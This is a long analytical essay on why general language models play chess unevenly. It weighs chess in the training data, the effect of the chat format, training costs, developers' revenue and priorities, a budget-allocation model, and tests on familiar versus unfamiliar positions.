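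These are shares of documents, and a chess game is a short document. If the average game were a quarter as long as the average document, 4% of documents would be only about 1% of the text. The post makes the same point and gives a rough guess of 1% or less. It also mentions that OpenAI might have added the chess in a later round of training. Even 1% would be a lot of chess. In a collection of a trillion tokens, it would be ten billion tokens, or tens of millions of games at a few hundred tokens each. The estimate is for two other models, however, so GPT-4's share is uncertain.

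Karpathy's simpler account is that GPT-4 outplayed GPT-3.5 because of added chess data. He gave it at an event on 20 April 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). He concluded that users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever developers put into the training mix, according to the interview transcript. His remarks are mostly compatible with what Burns and colleagues published, but go further on three points.

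Burns and colleagues did not say that there was a "huge amount" of chess data, as he did, but the estimate from davinci-002 makes it believable. His claim that the decision was deliberate is a reasonable inference from the rating filter. His comparison with GPT-3.5 is the weakest part, because Burns and colleagues did not discuss GPT-3.5's training data, and the model that played at around 1800 had GPT-3.5 in its name. The chess data used to train davinci-002 and babbage-002 also suggests that GPT-4 was not the only OpenAI model trained on plenty of it.

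Burns and colleagues at OpenAI worked with models of very different sizes, all trained on the same collection as GPT-4. Without any fine-tuning, the larger models solved more chess puzzles. They all had the same chess data, so the difference can't come from the data alone, and general growth in ability must have contributed too. Karpathy was arguing against people who saw only general progress, and these results suggest that both sides were partly right.

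No one outside OpenAI knows why the chess games were in the training data. One Hacker News commenter guessed that OpenAI had treated chess as a benchmark worth winning, and a reply pointed out that a chess test had been added to OpenAI's public collection of tests. This suggests that someone thought chess worth measuring, but it does not show that anyone trained a model to pass the test. Another commenter suggested that an employee preparing the training data had some spare time and a personal interest in chess, and that nobody repeated the effort for later models. The rating filter is consistent with both explanations. If the second is correct, the episode reveals little about company strategy, but it means that one person could teach a general model to play respectable chess as a side project.

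### Why one old model outplayed its successors

If OpenAI's models had trained on so much chess, the chat models should have played well too. In November 2024 Dynomight pitted 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting, and only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. Rauno, in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a forum summary, lists the four explanations that Dynomight considered:

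- Large models learn chess in pretraining, and the later training that makes them follow instructions destroys the ability.
- GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had trained on more chess games than the others.
- Some transformer designs suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model needs a large enough share of chess to become good at it.

The first explanation had some earlier support, since people had noticed in 2023 that OpenAI's chat models played much worse than its completion models. But Dynomight found no gap of that size between other companies' chat and completion models, and there should have been one if instruction training destroyed chess ability in general. A simpler explanation is that the other companies' models were weaker at chess before instruction training.

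The test's design made the models harder to compare. According to excerpts quoted on Hacker News, an OpenAI model had ten attempts to produce a legal move before Dynomight's program picked one at random. Dynomight ran the other companies' models in a compressed form, which can reduce quality. Those models also played much worse if the prompt ended with a space. A commenter on Rauno's summary objected that Dynomight had handicapped models that only continue text by giving them instructions.

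Willison reported that the prompt changes Dynomight tried next brought GPT-4o almost level with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4o had therefore kept most of the chess it learned in pretraining. A list of moves on its own looks like the game records in its training data, and the natural continuation is another move. In a chat, the list is part of a conversation, and the model had seen far fewer games in that format.

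Other evidence supports this. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that a special prompt enabled ChatGPT to checkmate Stockfish's first level in 25 moves. Rauno notes that in a separate test by Adam Karvonen, many of GPT-4's losses to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves. Dynomight read an OpenAI employee's public post as showing that fine-tuning on about 100 chess examples brought the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of the instruct version. A hundred examples can teach a model the form its answers should take if it already knows how to play, but they are too few to teach it to play at 1800.

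Format cannot be the whole explanation, because a prompt only elicits abilities the model learned in pretraining. Willison observed at the time that no other company's models had played chess well, and he credited OpenAI's chess data. OpenAI's models learned to play well from that data, but the chat format hid much of their ability.

Several Hacker News readers suspected that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct secretly passed positions to a chess engine, but none offered proof. One proposed testing the model on an invented variant of chess. Others pointed out that this wouldn't settle the question, because a model trained on ordinary games and an engine built for them would both fail. Illegal moves are a better clue, because an engine would have made none, while about 0.3% of the model's moves were illegal over 180 games against Stockfish and GPT-4. The model's strength of about 1800 also resembles that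 of a model imitating the kind of games OpenAI had collected, whereas a company secretly using Stockfish would have had to weaken it on purpose to reach that level.

This history supports the claim that a general model can gain useful chess skill from pretraining data. It also shows that changes unrelated to chess, such as the move to chat, can remove that skill. To keep its models good at chess, a developer would need to give the game some attention with each new generation.

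### Cost and harm to other abilities

Further training on one subject can make a network worse at others, so a developer that added chess would have to check that the model's other abilities hadn't declined. Burns and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that fine-tuned models often perform poorly outside the subject of their training examples, and sometimes do worse than the original model given a plain prompt. Even within chess, the makers of Queen guarded against forgetting by continuing to include some of the easier questions when they moved on to harder ones.

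They took no such precaution for SmolLM3's other abilities, and had no reason to, since they wanted a chess system. In the seven rounds they changed the language model's parameters along with the bridge. They then judged the result on its moves and its chess analyses, so their results do not show whether it could still write code or answer a history question. One hint of damage is that a language model grading the analyses gave Queen 4.45 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.94 for the similarly sized C1-4B and 4.96 or more for the general models. The researchers did not grade SmolLM3 before its chess training, so the lower mark might come from some other part of the procedure.

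The first stage of Queen's training suggests a way round the problem. SmolLM3's own parameters stayed fixed while the bridge learned to read Leela, so a developer could have switched off the bridge whenever there was no chessboard and had exactly the original model back. But at that stage the system only answered factual questions about the board. Its playing strength came later, after the researchers had begun to change the language model.

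Mixing chess into pretraining carries less risk of forgetting, because the model trains on its other data at the same time. For example, OpenAI included chess games in the pretraining data for GPT-4, which it sold as a general model. GPT-4 was among the best models of its day at many other tasks, so the chess did no obvious harm. A small loss cannot be ruled out, because OpenAI has not published results for an otherwise identical model trained without the games.

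Two current general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, play at the level of strong amateurs and also write software, so one model can combine respectable chess with broad ability. Google and OpenAI have not said how much of the models' chess ability comes from chess data and how much from better general reasoning. If a large part is a by-product of training on mathematics and code, the companies spent almost nothing extra to reach today's level, but that would be little guide to the cost of further improvement.

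That price is the weakest part of the evidence. The $652 in the Princeton study paid only for GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses. It did not cover training the bridge for up to 240,000 steps or generating more than a million further examples. Those costs are still likely to be small for a company that trains leading models. If chess made up 1% of the tokens in pretraining, it would use roughly 1% of the computation, which could still cost a lot in a very expensive training run. The chess text would also replace other text or make the run longer.

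The premise therefore holds up well for moderate strength. A developer can train a general model to play at the level of a competent amateur, and OpenAI apparently did so in 2023 with ordinary game records. The premise is less certain for grandmaster strength. Queen reached that level with a chess network attached, and the best general model in the same tests was about 500 points behind. A large developer might close that gap by training on engine-checked positions, and nothing in these studies suggests that this is impossible. But the small models that researchers fine-tuned without a chess network did not come close, and it is not known how much of that was due to their size.

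A developer could test this directly by training the same model twice, once with a large amount of engine-checked chess data and once without, and comparing the two on chess and on other tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 models don't provide this comparison because they all trained on the same chess games.

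## How revenue and product design direct training effort

The second premise of the commercial argument is that developers direct their effort to what serves their business. If they do, the path from revenue to ability should be traceable. The company assigns researchers and computing power to the products that bring in most of the money, the researchers build or buy training environments for the skills those products need, and the models improve most at those skills. Developers tell investors a good deal about revenue, and outsiders can test what the models do. But evidence about the steps in between, where developers decide what to train for, comes mostly from general statements of priorities and remarks by well-connected observers.

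### Which products earn the money

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's was $16.96 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's figure comes from the prospectus it filed with the US regulator before selling shares to the public, and OpenAI's comes from press reports about a call with investors. The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales.

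Business customers account for most of OpenAI's recent growth. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters, that consumer revenue grew by 20%, and that each now supplies about half of the total, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion. If B is the business part of that and C the consumer part, then

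B + C = 6.7

2B + 1.2C = 10

Friar's figures are consistent, and they imply that OpenAI's quarterly revenue from businesses grew from $2.45 billion to $4.9 billion while the rest grew from $4.25 billion to $5.1 billion. Businesses therefore supplied about half of the revenue but nearly three-quarters of the growth. Friar attributed the growth to code, cybersecurity products and assistants for companies, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

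About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but only nearly 100 million pay for it. OpenAI's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, about 2% of the company's total annual rate of $50 billion in September. Anthropic has no advertising business, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

Anthropic depends more heavily on businesses. In the first half of 2026, customers who pay by usage supplied $13.06 billion of its $16.29 billion in revenue, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus. Subscriptions supplied the other 20%, and because these include team and company plans, individual subscribers must account for less than that. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that 11,900 customers were each spending more than $100,000 a year by the end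 of September, up from 950 a year earlier. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from coding is harder to establish. Its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment site inter.capital. The research firm PitchBook (2026) also gives $2.5 billion, "and growing". Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $4.7 billion, equivalent to $19 billion a year, so Claude Code accounted for roughly 13%.

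That percentage leaves out a lot of coding, because other companies sell programming tools that run on Anthropic's models. In August 2025, two of them, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, reportedly accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue of $4 billion a year (Willison, 2026, *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*). Coding is clearly one of Anthropic's main sources of income, but any single percentage for 2026 would be a guess.

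Spending per person shows more directly why developers want this work. In the third quarter of 2026, people on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. This comparison overstates the gap, because it sets the heaviest Claude Code users against the average user without it. But Willison, who calls himself a moderately heavy user, found that his 30 days of coding with agents from both companies would have cost $2,180 at the prices businesses pay.

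### Priorities, staff and computing power

Anthropic states in its prospectus that it organises its research priorities, product plans and sales teams around business uses, according to 极客公园. No other statement by a developer links income to research so plainly. Such statements appeal to investors, but a company that misled them in a prospectus would risk lawsuits. The statement does not rule out research with other aims or show how much of it Anthropic does.

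Anthropic's accounting is consistent with this pattern. The company books the computing power that free users consume as a sales and marketing expense, and it excludes individual subscribers when it measures how quickly existing customers increase their spending. If only free users wanted a skill, the company would have to justify developing it as a form of advertising.

OpenAI has likewise shifted resources to Codex, its own coding agent, and dropped its video app and some other projects, according to reporting by The Information that 孙 relays. Dropping a product is better evidence of a company's priorities than stating them, because the company gives up something it had already paid to build. OpenAI is also promoting Codex to win business customers from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). But it still develops products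 for consumers, who supply half of its revenue, and released a new image model in September.

A model that programs well can speed up its developer's own research as well as earn money from customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Skill at chess does little to advance a developer's research or bring in revenue.

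Computing power is also scarce. Anthropic reports that customers want more of it than the company can supply, so processors used for chess training are unavailable to paying customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, which is slightly more than two dollars of revenue per dollar of computing. An extra dollar of computing would probably bring in less than that average, but the cost of a chess project still includes lost sales as well as chips and electricity.

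Big computing contracts are poor evidence about training. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity and said the deal would let it raise usage limits for Claude Code. Willison inferred that the capacity was for serving customers rather than training models.

The most specific claim about staff comes from Andrej Karpathy. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he gave two reasons for models' dramatic progress in programming and computer security. First, a computer can check the results, for example by running tests on the code. Second, the work is worth more to business customers, so "the biggest fraction of the team is focused on improving them". Karpathy spoke as an outsider and gave no headcount, and the biggest fraction need not be a majority.

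In May 2026 Willison classed 229 of OpenAI's 703 open jobs and 105 of Anthropic's 390 as enterprise sales and support. These figures show that both companies want to sell to businesses, but they don't measure how researchers divide their time between business tasks and games such as chess.

### "Verifiable" and "labs care"

In his talk *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy (2026) expanded on his two conditions for strong abilities, "verifiable" and "labs care". He said that developers create more training environments for economically valuable skills, and models become especially good at them.

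Karpathy treated the first condition, that results can be checked, as less strict than the second, that developers care about the subject. He said almost anything can be made checkable to some extent, and suggested that a panel of language models could judge writing. If he is right, a subject that is hard to check is mainly one that costs more to train, and a developer that cares enough can pay. Chess already meets the first condition, so on his account the models' weakness at it has to come from developers' lack of interest.

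Outsiders rarely observe directly how much a developer cares about an ability. They infer it from how good the model is, so developer interest can explain any result. Revenue is separate evidence of what a developer has reason to care about. It supports the explanation well for programming, which earns developers money, is one of their stated priorities, and is an area where models have improved.

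Commercial priorities do less well at explaining one of Karpathy's own examples. He said that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a 100,000-line program, but when he asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, its answer was to walk because the distance was so short. The answer is useless because the car has to be at the car wash. Karpathy called this sort of failure a mystery and allowed that it might mean "something is slightly off" with the models. Commercial priorities may explain why nobody trained for that question, but they do not explain why so much other training failed to help, so other causes of uneven ability could be at work.

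An older example suggests that developers also respond to embarrassment. Models were notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and Karpathy believed that developers had since patched this. If the fix was deliberate, it was presumably meant to stop people from making fun of the models, since nobody pays for letter-counting.

### Buying and building training environments

Spending on training environments would be the best evidence for the middle of the path, since it would show which skills developers pay to improve, but the available figures are too broad to show this. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 to build environments that train and test AI agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Its backers included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, who are well placed to know what AI developers will want to buy. But the $40 million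 is an investment in one supplier, so it does not measure what developers spend.

The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Some of these firms also sell training environments, but the estimate does not separate environments from other services. The six developers therefore spend at most about $500 million a year on environments from these firms, and the true amount may be far lower.

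Prices in this market would matter little for chess anyway, because a developer can download Stockfish and generate positions automatically. An environment for office work, by contrast, requires the developer to imitate the software, invent realistic tasks and write a checker for each one. The main costs of chess training would be computing power and staff time, both of which are already in demand for coding.

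### Whether income comes before ability

In programming, the skill came before most of the income, although the path described so far seems to run from income to effort to skill. Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and the company earned only about $1.2 billion in the first half of that year. Willison says coding agents became really useful with the models of November 2025, and Karpathy noticed the change in December, when he realized he had stopped correcting the code. Claude Code's revenue more than doubled over the next three months or so, and Anthropic's total revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026.

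Anthropic must therefore have trained its models for coding when it was still hoping for most of the returns. OpenAI also spends far more than it earns. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue for the quarter. Investors covered the loss because they expect much larger sales later.

The second premise is more accurate if it refers to expected value. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper by Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) of the think tank CNAS, assumes that companies direct research to fit commercial incentives. It names four possible sources of return: businesses, consumers, governments and a company's own internal use of AI. A company can put effort into any of these years before it earns anything. This weaker version is easier to defend, but it makes it harder to show that any particular project was uncommercial, because somebody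 may have hoped that it would pay.

### Dividing a training budget

A simple economic model makes the premise more exact. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget of training effort, which covers both staff time and computing power, and divides it between domains such as coding, writing and chess. The marginal value of a domain is what the developer would gain from one more unit of effort there:

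marginal value = extra revenue + reputation + internal use + transfer

Transfer counts here because training in one domain may improve a model's work in others. The developer does best by moving effort to wherever the next unit is worth most, until no further move would help. At that point, for every domain that receives some effort and could still use more,

marginal value of the domain = λ

where λ is the common marginal cost, meaning the value that a unit of effort would have had in its best alternative use. A domain whose first unit is worth less than λ receives nothing. A small domain can also reach the limit of what it can absorb while its last unit is still worth more than λ.

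An invented example shows how sharply this can separate two domains. A developer has 80 units of effort. The x-th unit spent on coding is worth 10 − 0.1x, so the first is worth 9.9 and each later unit is worth 0.1 less than the one before. Each of the first 5 units spent on chess is worth 1, and any further units are worth nothing.

If all 80 units go to coding, the last one is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Moving it to chess would lose 2 and gain 1, so chess gets nothing. If chess is instead worth 4 per unit, the developer moves five units to chess, which is all that chess can use, and keeps 75 on coding. Those five units were worth 2.4, 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 in coding, or 11 in total, and are worth 20 in chess.

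| Invented case | Budget | Coding | Chess | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess worth 1 per unit | 80 | 80 | 0 | 476 |
| Chess worth 2.25 per unit | 80 | 77 | 3 | 476.45 |
| Chess worth 4 per unit | 80 | 75 | 5 | 485 |
| Chess worth 1 per unit, larger budget | 95 | 90 | 5 | 495.5 |

In this example, chess gets no effort when its value is below 2 per unit, and as much as it can use when its value is above 2.4. An outsider who saw the developer ignore chess could conclude that it was worth less than 2 per unit, but not that it was worthless. A moderate rise in its value could change the decision, perhaps because a rival had started to boast about its own model's chess rating.

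The last row shows that chess can also gain when its value stays the same. With 95 units to spend, the developer gets less and less from further coding effort, until chess becomes worth doing at 1 per unit. Real budgets have grown enormously, which ought to help minor skills, but the list of valuable uses has grown too. A developer with customers waiting for computing power probably still has more valuable things to do.

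Starting costs can make small projects not worth doing. Suppose that building the chess environment and checking the model's other abilities costs 10. In the example, chess at 4 per unit brings a net gain of only 9 before that cost, so the developer would not train the model for chess, even though each unit of chess effort is worth more than the coding effort it replaces.

The model predicts a developer's effort, which only partly determines ability. If training on code and mathematics also improves chess a little, an AI model's chess can get better while the developer spends nothing on it. A developer's lack of interest in chess would therefore explain why its AI models play worse than they could, but how much worse also depends on how well other training transfers to chess.

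Many people also make a company's decisions, and they don't all work from a single list of marginal values. If Karpathy's story is right that someone at OpenAI simply decided to add chess games to GPT-4's training data, the decision may never have involved a comparison of marginal values. The marginal-value model explains large commitments, such as moving a team from a video app to a coding agent, more reliably than side projects that one employee can finish in a few weeks.

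### Speed, price and older models

Product design can also hide chess ability that a model already has, sometimes for commercial reasons unrelated to training.

Thinking time is expensive. At OpenAI's pay-per-use prices, the games GPT-5.6 Sol played at high effort cost $15 each, so one or two could use up the monthly fee for a cheaper consumer subscription, which is about $10 to $20. OpenAI's own costs may be lower than those prices, but it still has an obvious reason to limit the thinking time its models spend on a subscriber's chess game, and to allow even less on a free user's. Less thinking leads to worse moves, as the tests of o4-mini showed.

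Developers also compete on price. OpenAI won back customers in 2026 partly through aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which by OpenAI's own figures matched the larger GPT-6 Astra on a test of difficult programming at about a fifth of the cost per task. Anthropic tells investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

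Making a model cheaper takes effort too, and the developer will check most carefully that quality holds up on the work customers pay for. A cheap model that matches an expensive one at programming may still be worse at chess. Customers may never notice the difference, and the developer may not have tested for it.

In April 2026 Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode used a much older and weaker model than the rest of the service. When he asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024, which fits a model from the time of GPT-4o. Models don't always report their cutoffs reliably, but Karpathy had independently described the feature as free and, he thought, "slightly orphaned". He contrasted it with OpenAI's best paid coding model, which could work for an hour and restructure an entire code base.

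Anyone who asked ChatGPT aloud for a chess move that month probably got it from the same generation of model that had lost to the Atari. A bad move would have resulted from OpenAI's choice of model for a free feature, and would not have been evidence of how the company had trained its newest one. Many people would still have taken the answer as a sample of what AI could do in 2026.

### A chess engine as a substitute for training

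A developer can also let the model call a chess engine, an option that Demis Hassabis raised. An engine needs very little computing power. Carlini ran his version of Stockfish on a Pentium Pro machine with 64 megabytes of memory that would have cost four or five thousand dollars new in the mid-1990s, and perhaps a thousand by 1997.

This computer played at about 2846 Elo with one second per move and about 3180 with 30 seconds. Carlini's estimate of 3300 for a slow tournament game, where a player has around six minutes per move, is an extrapolation. Tripling the thinking time from 10 seconds to 30 had added about 70 points. Six minutes is 12 times as long as 30 seconds, or a little more than two triplings, which would raise the rating to roughly 3350. He lowered this to 3300 because the gains probably shrink as the time grows. The estimate is rough, but the exact figure matters little because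 even the one-second version would beat almost any human.

His scale differs from the one the Princeton researchers used to rate general models, but even at one second per move the old computer is so far ahead of the models that the difference hardly matters.

The set-up also resembles what a developer would need. Carlini's machine receives a position in FEN and a time limit, and replies when the time is up. One ordinary modern server could do the same for a great many customers. In the allocation model, an engine removes much of the value of training a model to play chess. If chess were worth 4 per unit without an engine, and the engine met three-quarters of the demand, chess training would be worth 1 per unit and the developer in the example would spend nothing on it.

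Carlini asked Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 to write the program. They had to fit a modern engine into a 32-bit machine with very little memory and supply a tiny operating system that starts from a floppy disk. Stockfish's developers had already done the hard work on chess, but the language models turned their engine into a working player much stronger than any general model on record.

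A model that can write and run programs can get good moves from a chess engine, so training in programming has some of the value that training in chess would have. But an engine returns a move and a score, and a player who wants to know why a move was a mistake still needs something that understands the position and can explain it in plain words.

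## How much of the uneven profile commerce explains

A developer with little to gain from chess has a reason to neglect it, and that neglect would make its model weak at chess. But a developer that cared a lot about chess could still produce a weak player, because four other causes could also shape a model's capability profile, its pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

### Rival causes and what they predict

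The five explanations lead to different expectations:

- If commercial attention decides the profile, models should be best at work that customers pay for. Developers with different customers should produce models with different strengths, and a neglected skill should improve quickly once a developer takes it up.
- If ease of checking decides it, models should be strong wherever a computer can mark the result, whether or not anyone pays for it.
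- If the supply of data decides it, models should do well on tasks with many examples to learn from, and badly on cases unlike those examples.
- If the architecture (the design of the network) sets the limit, models should keep failing at tasks that need an exact record of a changing situation, even after heavy training.
- If one general ability lifts all skills together, a model that is better at one thing should be better at nearly everything, and chess should improve without special attention.

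Andrej Karpathy's account combines ease of checking with developers' interest, which he put down to revenue and market size in a post that traeai reproduced. MarketNews, in an unofficial write-up of his interview, offers a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Taken literally, the formula fails on chess. It multiplies its factors, so the result is close to zero if any factor is. Chess has almost no economic value to a developer, yet GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of about 1800 in 2023. The formula also counts economic value twice, because economic value works mainly by attracting training attention. Prestige or one employee's enthusiasm can attract that attention too.

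### Five abilities compared

The entries below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Ability | Can a computer check it? | Data | Direct revenue | Prestige | Present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, with an engine | Very plentiful | Very little | Fairly high | Strong amateur |
| Competition mathematics | Yes, if the answer is known | Moderate | Very little | High | Far above the average competitor |
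| Coding | Largely, by running tests | Very plentiful | Very high | High | Very strong |
| Prose writing | Only through human or AI judges | Very plentiful | Moderate | Moderate | No agreed measure |
| Everyday common sense | Single questions, but not the whole range | Plentiful, but writers leave out the obvious | Indirect | Low, though failures embarrass | Good, with odd failures |

Coding is the least informative case, because nearly every explanation predicts strength there. Competition mathematics is more informative, because nobody buys answers to contest problems. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 on the 2025 AIME, an American contest on which human entrants averaged 6.24. A model can therefore be strong at a task that brings in no direct revenue. Developers may still have had commercial reasons to train on mathematics, if it improves the reasoning that customers pay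 for.

Ease of checking is an explanation that fits both mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear speed-up in several measures of AI progress, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024. Those measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Writing is the obvious task to compare, but without an agreed measure of good prose, nobody can say how large the difference is.

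Commercial priorities don't explain the failure on Karpathy's car-wash question well. A better explanation is that people rarely write down that a car has to be present to be washed, and that no checker covers the endless range of similar questions.

Chess is informative because two of the usual excuses for a model's weakness, difficult grading and scarce data, don't apply. An engine can grade any move, and the data are free. In September 2025 the website Lichess offered 5.3 million puzzles and 289 million positions with Stockfish's evaluations, according to Wen and colleagues. If a developer left these files out of its training data, the resulting shortage would be its own choice, and so a form of low attention.

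Models may be weak at chess because developers have given it little attention or because the networks' architecture suits it poorly. Competition mathematics also brings in little revenue and is easy to check, but models are much better at it. Developers may have worked harder on mathematics, or it may suit the networks better because a solver can write down each step and refer back to it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

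If models mostly reuse what they have seen, their chess should get worse as positions become stranger. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this on 1,500 positions, 500 in each of three grades:

- Familiar positions are well-known openings. Each occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of about 2.7 million games between strong players.
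- Intermediate positions follow ten random legal moves by each side. They do not appear in the database but still resemble the early part of an ordinary game.
- Unfamiliar positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Few could arise in a real game.

Each model received the position in FEN and had to name the strongest move. The researchers measured quality in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn:

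centipawn loss = Stockfish's evaluation before the move − its evaluation after the move

They limited the loss to between 0 and 1,000. A loss below 10 means the move was about as good as Stockfish's choice, and a loss well above 100 means it was a blunder. The table shows the share of illegal moves and the average loss on legal ones, in the order familiar, intermediate, unfamiliar.

| Model | Illegal moves (%) | Average loss on legal moves |
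|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 / 82.4 / 95.8 | 54 / 394 / 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 / 28.0 / 67.6 | 36 / 325 / 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 / 21.0 / 65.0 | 26 / 292 / 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 / 0 / 12.4 | 9 / 70 / 186 |

Without extended reasoning, the OpenAI models made mostly illegal moves on unfamiliar boards, and their legal moves were no better than legal moves picked at random. But on familiar positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost only about a quarter as much as random play.

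Models from other companies declined in the same way. At the lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% on familiar positions to 51.6% on unfamiliar ones, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Claude's higher figure is partly an effect of the test set-up, because on 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions it began reasoning in prose, against instructions, and reached the 1,024-token limit. Without those truncated answers, its rate was 54.3%.

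With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the first two grades and far fewer in the third. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless stress the limits of the improvement. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on an average unfamiliar position, compared with 3,400 on a familiar one, and each thousand tokens produced a smaller relative gain on the unfamiliar ones. With illegal moves counted as a loss of 1,000, moderate reasoning raised the ratio of its loss on unfamiliar positions to its loss on familiar ones from about 16 to 25. They suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised.

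The ratio is a poor basis for that conclusion. GPT-5's loss on familiar positions fell almost to zero, so dividing by it gives a large ratio even though the absolute gap between the two grades shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287. Leela Chess Zero, the specialist engine used for comparison, also had a loss about 14 times higher in its worst grade than in its best, although it never made an illegal move. Part of the decline must come from the positions, because a single mistake does much more damage in some than in others.

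The illegal moves are stronger evidence, as Pleiss and colleagues argue, because the rules are the same on every board. But one rule accounts for many of them. A player in check, meaning that the king is under attack, must deal with the attack at once, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. The player to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning broke the rules in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions with a check (about 59 positions) and 0.9% of those without (about two).

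Checks do not fully explain the rise in illegal moves. Even in positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the intermediate grade to 51.7% in the unfamiliar one. Models therefore apply the rules less reliably on unfamiliar boards when they do little reasoning.

The study didn't test people on these positions, so it doesn't show how well they would do. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices and experts spotted double checks with error rates below 1%, even with letters instead of the usual piece symbols, but that is a much narrower task than playing a position. The three grades also differ in the number of pieces and legal moves, not only in familiarity.

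The study also does not establish why familiarity matters so much. The result would be the same if the developer never trained the model on random boards or if the network could not learn the rules in a general form. Training a similar network on chess and then testing it on unfamiliar boards would distinguish these explanations.

### Whether the models have a picture of the board

Gary Marcus blames the design of language models, which keep no explicit record of the board. He calls such a record a world model, a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some part of the world. For example, an ant searching for food keeps track of its position and can walk straight home. Marcus argues that chess shows the lack of a world model especially well because the rules are stable and the training data is enormous. He told Communications of the ACM that generative AI does not work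 for the formal reasoning that chess needs.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) takes a similar view. In its game-playing tests, about 10% of the language models' moves were invalid, with more errors later in the game. The paper attributes this to a growing mismatch between the model's internal picture and the real board. A program that checked each move against an explicit record of the board could not make such errors.

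The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Late positions are rarer in the training data, so a shortage of similar examples would produce the same decline. A model would make occasional illegal moves whether its record of the board was imperfect or missing.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár ran a more direct test in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). They trained a transformer on about 525 million chess positions labelled with Stockfish's best move, leaving out every position with an extra queen or another combination of pieces that only pawn promotion can produce. They then tested the network on kinds of boards it had never seen.

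The network chose a legal move on all the ordinary test positions and on at least 96% of the boards in most of the unfamiliar sets. Its lowest rate was 90%, on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. It had 270 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and it did no written reasoning.

These boards were less chaotic than those of Pleiss and colleagues, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The experiment still shows that a transformer can learn the rules well enough to apply them in new situations. If a general model cannot do this, the cause is more likely to be its training than a basic limitation of transformers.

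Good play carried over less well. On the boards full of knights, the network's move matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. It played Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, about as well as standard chess, with Lichess ratings of 1571 and 1550. But its rating was only 1178 in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king.

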